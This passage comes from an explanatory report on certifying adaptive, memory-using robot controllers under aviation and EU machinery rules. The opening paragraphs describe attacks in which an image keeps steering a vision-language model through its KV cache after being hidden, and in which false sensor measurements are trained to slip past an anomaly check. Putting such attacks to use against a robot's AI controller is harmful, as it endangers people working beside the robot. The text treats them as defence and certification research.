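Resets can also be incomplete. Language and vision-language models usually store intermediate results for everything in their context to avoid recalculating them. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) shows that an image can keep influencing a model after the software hides it, because the stored results for later text already contain information from the image. The experiment didn't involve a robot, but some robots that run on such models also drop old images to save space. To remove an image's influence, the software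 would have to discard or recalculate everything the model processed after it, including any summary the model wrote while it could see the image. That takes time, and the robot may need to pause.

Of these defences, only cross-checking against another sensor can distinguish a push from a real change in the plant. In the example, a force sensor would measure d directly, so the controller could subtract it before estimating a. But the second sensor has to be independent. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes work by Khazraei and colleagues, who trained false measurements to mislead an estimator while keeping its prediction errors too small to trigger an alarm. A check that compares the robot's predictions with the same compromised sensor could therefore miss the attack.

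Even an independent check restricts adaptation if the robot has to wait for both sensors to agree. A camera may confirm that a floor is wet, but it can't detect a worn joint or the weight of a closed box. If the robot can't adapt to anything that only one sensor detects, it loses much of the benefit of adapting. An adversary who can't mislead the robot might still blind the second sensor, which would keep the robot from adapting to a real change.

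Any defence has to act early. Wu and colleagues retrained their policy on states that the patch had caused, then switched from the original policy to the retrained one after different delays, leaving the patch in view. On the long tasks, the original policy recovered in 8% of episodes. The retrained policy recovered in 47% when it took over after 0.4 seconds, but in 21% when it took over after two seconds. By then the robot was in a worse physical state, and correcting a false belief would not have repaired that.

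## Can such a controller be certified under present rules?

Before an aircraft or an industrial robot goes on sale, its maker has to show that it meets written safety requirements. Depending on the case, the maker, a government authority or an independent assessor judges whether it does. The strictest software rules come from aviation. They assume that engineers can establish before the first flight how the software will behave, which is much harder for a controller that adapts in context.

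### Testing the software that flies

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first grade the software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). They then write requirements, break them down until a programmer can implement them, and link each piece of code to the requirement it serves.

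Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests execute. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and levels B and A have stricter measures. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing. Version control ensures that the program on the aircraft is the one that passed the tests.

Code coverage can reveal little about a controller with memory, because it records which code ran but not what was in the memory at the time. For example, the toy arm's program has two lines and no branches, so a single test executes all of it. A test with an empty hand and h at zero passes because the hand stays still, but the same code raises the hand 9 cm if h starts at 5.

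DO-178C partly addresses memory. Autopilots have long contained filters and integrators, and testers have to run these for many cycles. This works because an engineer can write down what the memory should do. For the toy arm, a requirement might be that the load estimate corrects 95% of an error within 0.3 seconds, and a test of fifteen steps would confirm it (0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035). Nobody can write such a requirement for the eight unitless numbers in *RMA*, because training determined what they mean.

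Networks without memory have a similar problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that a designer can't trace thousands of weights back to higher-level requirements. An adapting network therefore has two problems under DO-178C, because nobody wrote requirements for either its weights or its memory.

### What the adaptive-systems studies proposed

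US agencies studied adaptive software well before learned robot controllers became common. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer et al., 2015), written for NASA, surveys the adaptive and intelligent algorithms proposed for civil aircraft and lists the certification gaps for each type. It attributes the difficulty of certifying these algorithms to the principle that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation.

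Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, examined DO-178C for the FAA. They define an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback when the system or its environment changes. The definition doesn't mention weights, so it covers a frozen policy whose hidden state changes. They note that adaptive systems had been used in industrial plants and missiles but not in civil aviation.

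Wilkinson and colleagues found it extremely difficult to say which DO-178C objectives still apply to adaptive systems in general, because the systems differ so much. They found the question manageable for a single example controller and tabulated how adaptation affected each objective for it. They also proposed extra objectives for the whole system, to consider before writing the software.

The history of adaptive control supports starting with the whole system. In the toy loop that became unstable after 19.5 minutes, the program did what its designer specified. A perfect software test would therefore have found no fault, and only an analysis of the closed loop could have predicted the failure.

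### Where aviation regulators draw the line

The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI is trained offline and does not change in operation, so engineers can assess it before use and again with each update. The FAA expects its existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI, although it still needs new assurance methods to apply them.

Learning AI changes while it operates, so nobody can qualify each new version. The FAA therefore wants engineers to assure the learning process itself, which it regards as a research topic that may need new regulations. It mentions active monitoring and recurrent certification as possibilities. The SafeAdapt method, which keeps retrained weights inside a certified region, is an early attempt at assuring the learning process, though so far only in small grid worlds.

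In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes offline learning, in which developers freeze the model at the end of development, from online learning, in which the model's parameters change continuously in response to data from operation. EASA does not accept applications that use online learning at this stage.

EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. For supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, it initially accepts no components at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, it accepts only level D. The 2024 paper left reinforcement learning for a later issue. *RMA* would therefore have been out of scope regardless of how its memory worked, because its base policy was trained with reinforcement learning. The transformer that Smith and colleagues trained to imitate an expert would count as supervised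 and offline, but it would still have to perform well enough.

The formal rules are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal prevents "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". Developers would train offline and introduce each new model through a documented change process.

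A second proposal is supposed to connect these specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would come in 2026. When EASA (2026) described its recent AI work to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed the first proposal but not the second. In June, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

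Industry is writing a companion standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limits the first issue to non-adaptive, supervised models at level C or below. The committee planned to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

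Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos argue that air transport currently has no accepted way to show that a reinforcement-learning system complies, and therefore no legal framework for deploying one safely. They propose new certification requirements for such systems.

### Is a frozen policy static?

A manufacturer could argue that a policy with frozen weights is static even though its memory changes. The robot runs the same file that passed the tests, and no other version exists, so the FAA's reason for treating learning AI differently doesn't seem to apply. If an engineer clears the memory and replays the recorded inputs, the policy produces the same actions, apart from any deliberate randomness. If memory alone made software dynamic, every autopilot with an integrator would be dynamic too.

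An assessor could reply that an unchanging file is weak evidence that a controller is static. A program that retrains a network during operation can also be an unchanging file, because the weights it rewrites are data in the computer's memory. The safety of a person standing next to the robot depends on what the robot will do in a given situation, and if the policy has memory, that depends on its history.

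The difference between memory and weights is also partly a matter of naming. The toy arm updates its load estimate by

h′ = h + 0.2 · (m − h)

which is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½(h − m)², with a step size of 0.2. In the arm's other equation, h multiplies 9.81, just as a weight multiplies an input. An engineer could call h a memory or a fast weight, and the hand would rise 9 cm either way.

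EASA's wording favours the manufacturer. Its definition of online learning depends on whether the model's parameters change, and in a policy with frozen weights they don't. The concept paper treats "adaptive learning" as another name for online learning. If NPA 2025-07 uses the same definition, its ban on adaptive learning doesn't cover changes to the hidden state.

Even so, the manufacturer would have to account for the memory. EASA defines a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and calls it stable if a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. If only sensor readings count as inputs, the toy arm is not stable by this definition, because identical readings can produce forces that differ by 49 newtons. The engineer therefore has to count h as an input too.

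For a controller that adapts in context, EASA's requirement for representative data would cover memories as well as sensor readings. The developer would have to show that the test data include the memories the robot will have in service, in realistic proportions. This is hard because the policy's own actions help create those memories, and an unfamiliar floor or load may produce new ones.

EASA wants records that let accident investigators trace which data and which model led to a decision. A robot running a frozen policy with memory has to record either the policy's hidden state or every input since its last reset, because the model's version number and the last sensor reading aren't enough to trace a decision. The instruments on X-15-3 similarly recorded its adaptive gain.

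The FAA's wording is less clear. Its main definition of learned AI, "static in the operating environment", could describe a policy with frozen weights. But in a footnote, the FAA considers it critical for safety whether the designer directly controls the algorithm or the algorithm "adapts in the operational environment". It is hard to deny that the second description fits a policy built to adapt during operation.

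The FAA's reasons also apply to such a policy. The agency warns that a learning system may learn inaccurate information or adapt in a way that makes it perform worse. A false friction estimate in a hidden state is an example of both. On balance this supports the assessor, but the roadmap isn't a binding rule. The FAA currently handles airborne AI through issue papers written for each project, so a manufacturer would have to ask the agency.

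The manufacturer's case is much weaker for a policy with fast weights. A policy like RoboTTT changes weights by gradient descent on data from operation, which comes close to meeting EASA's definition of online learning literally. The manufacturer could argue that fast weights are a memory rather than parameters, because EASA says training determines a model's parameters, and training sets only the fast weights' starting values and the rule for changing them. This is a fair mathematical description, but a regulator that has just excluded online learning is unlikely to accept it. Under the FAA's definition, the policy is learning AI because it contains a learning mechanism and produces different weights on every run.

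These classifications reflect the risk poorly. A frozen transformer that reads a long written record can keep repeating an error for months, yet it meets EASA's criterion for offline learning, while a small set of fast weights that the robot clears every minute probably does not. A rule based on how long the memory lasts and how much it can change the robot's actions would reflect the risk better.

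### Machinery on the ground

In the European Union, industrial robots come under machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market before then must comply with the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

Manufacturers may assess many kinds of machine themselves, but anything listed in Part A of the regulation's first annex needs an independent assessor. Items 5 and 6 cover safety components and systems built into machines that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A safety function protects people from a risk, for example by stopping a robot arm when somebody comes close.

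The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", but it applies the term to behaviour, not to parameters. A frozen policy that responds differently after half a second on a slippery floor changes its behaviour by itself, at least partly. The rule also covers only systems that use machine learning, which answers the manufacturer's best objection, that this reading would include a hand-written integrator.

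A manufacturer could still argue that the learning ended in the factory and that the robot only carries out a fixed function of its history. This reading is possible, but it plays down the words "behaviour" and "partially". The manufacturer could not make the same argument for a policy with fast weights, because that policy continues to learn in use. A cautious manufacturer would therefore plan for independent assessment of either kind of policy if it performs a safety function.

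Some people read items 5 and 6 more broadly. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes them simply as requirements for AI systems. On that reading, even a trained network without memory would need an independent assessor, and it wouldn't matter whether a frozen policy evolves.

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations warned that people might interpret some of the new provisions in different ways. According to ETUC, which opposed any delay, the associations asked the Commission to postpone independent assessment under items 5 and 6 until at least 24 months after its official guide settled the subject. Baker McKenzie expected official guidance in 2026.

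The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted on 8 July 2026, neither grants that delay nor defines the phrase. Most of it simplifies how the EU's AI Act is implemented, but one article changes machinery law so that the two don't overlap. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* confirms that the Machinery Regulation itself will still apply from January 2027.

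A robot that goes on sale in February 2027 could therefore need independent assessment about eighteen months before the detailed AI requirements must apply. The assessor would also have to decide what "self-evolving" means for a frozen policy.

The table gives the most likely result under each text. For machinery, it assumes that the policy performs a safety function.

| Text | What the classification depends on | Frozen weights, changing hidden state | Fast weights |
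|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016 study | Behaviour that changes through feedback | Adaptive | Adaptive |
| FAA, 2024 roadmap | Whether the AI adapts in operation | Unclear, but probably "learning" | "Learning" |
| EASA, 2024 concept paper | Whether parameters change in operation | Offline, so not excluded as online learning | Probably online, so not accepted |
| SAE International and EUROCAE, draft standard | Non-adaptive, supervised, offline | Depends on the meaning of "non-adaptive" | Probably outside |
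| European Union, Machinery Regulation | Self-evolving behaviour | Probably needs independent assessment | Needs independent assessment |

### Moving the safety function elsewhere

A manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a separate conventional component to protect people. Simplex works on the same principle.

Suppose a position sensor triggers a mechanical brake when the toy arm's hand rises 2 cm above its set height. After the 5 kg load slips out, the hand reaches that point in 0.12 seconds, moving at 0.28 m/s. If the brake takes 0.05 seconds to engage and then slows the hand at 5 m/s², the hand stops at about 4.2 cm, below the colleague's hand at 5 cm. If the brake takes 0.1 seconds to engage, the hand has slowed slightly by then, to 0.24 m/s, but has risen to 4.7 cm. It would need another 0.6 cm to stop, so it hits the colleague's hand.

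An assessor can test the sensor and the brake without knowing anything about the policy's memory, h, but h still affects the speed. The speed of 0.28 m/s came from the stale load estimate, and a worse estimate would produce a higher speed. The manufacturer therefore also needs a conventional speed limit, or the safety argument again depends on h.

With such a brake and speed limit, the policy no longer performs the safety function, so items 5 and 6 don't require independent assessment of the policy. The rest of the Machinery Regulation still applies, including the requirement that a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not take the machine outside its defined task and space. The manufacturer also has to consider harm that the brake can't prevent. For example, a brake that responds to height won't stop an arm from tipping a pan of hot oil within its permitted space.

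In aviation, a separate component can make a network easier to certify by making its failure less serious. If a wrong command from the network could destroy the aircraft, the network is at level A, which neither EASA nor the draft industry standard allows. If a conventional limiter ensures that the same command causes only a minor problem, the network might qualify at level D. EASA does not allow the level to be reduced for items inside the machine-learning part, so the designer probably has to show that the surrounding system limits the effect of a failure before assigning a level to the network.

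Small uncrewed aircraft are an easier place to start. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for them even where a failure could lead to loss of control, and it encourages developers to gain experience with these aircraft before attempting more critical applications.

Legged robots are a harder case because they may have no simple safe state. An industrial arm can usually cut its power and apply its brakes, but a walking humanoid that does the same may fall on someone nearby. It has to keep balancing to stop safely, and the adapting policy may be the only part that can do this on an unfamiliar floor or with an unknown load. Balancing then becomes part of the safety function, which brings the policy back within the scope of items 5 and 6.

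The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, doesn't solve this problem, since it was developed around arms that can stop where they are. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Meanwhile, a manufacturer can use a fence to keep people out of reach of a falling robot, and a gate switch to stop the robot when somebody enters.
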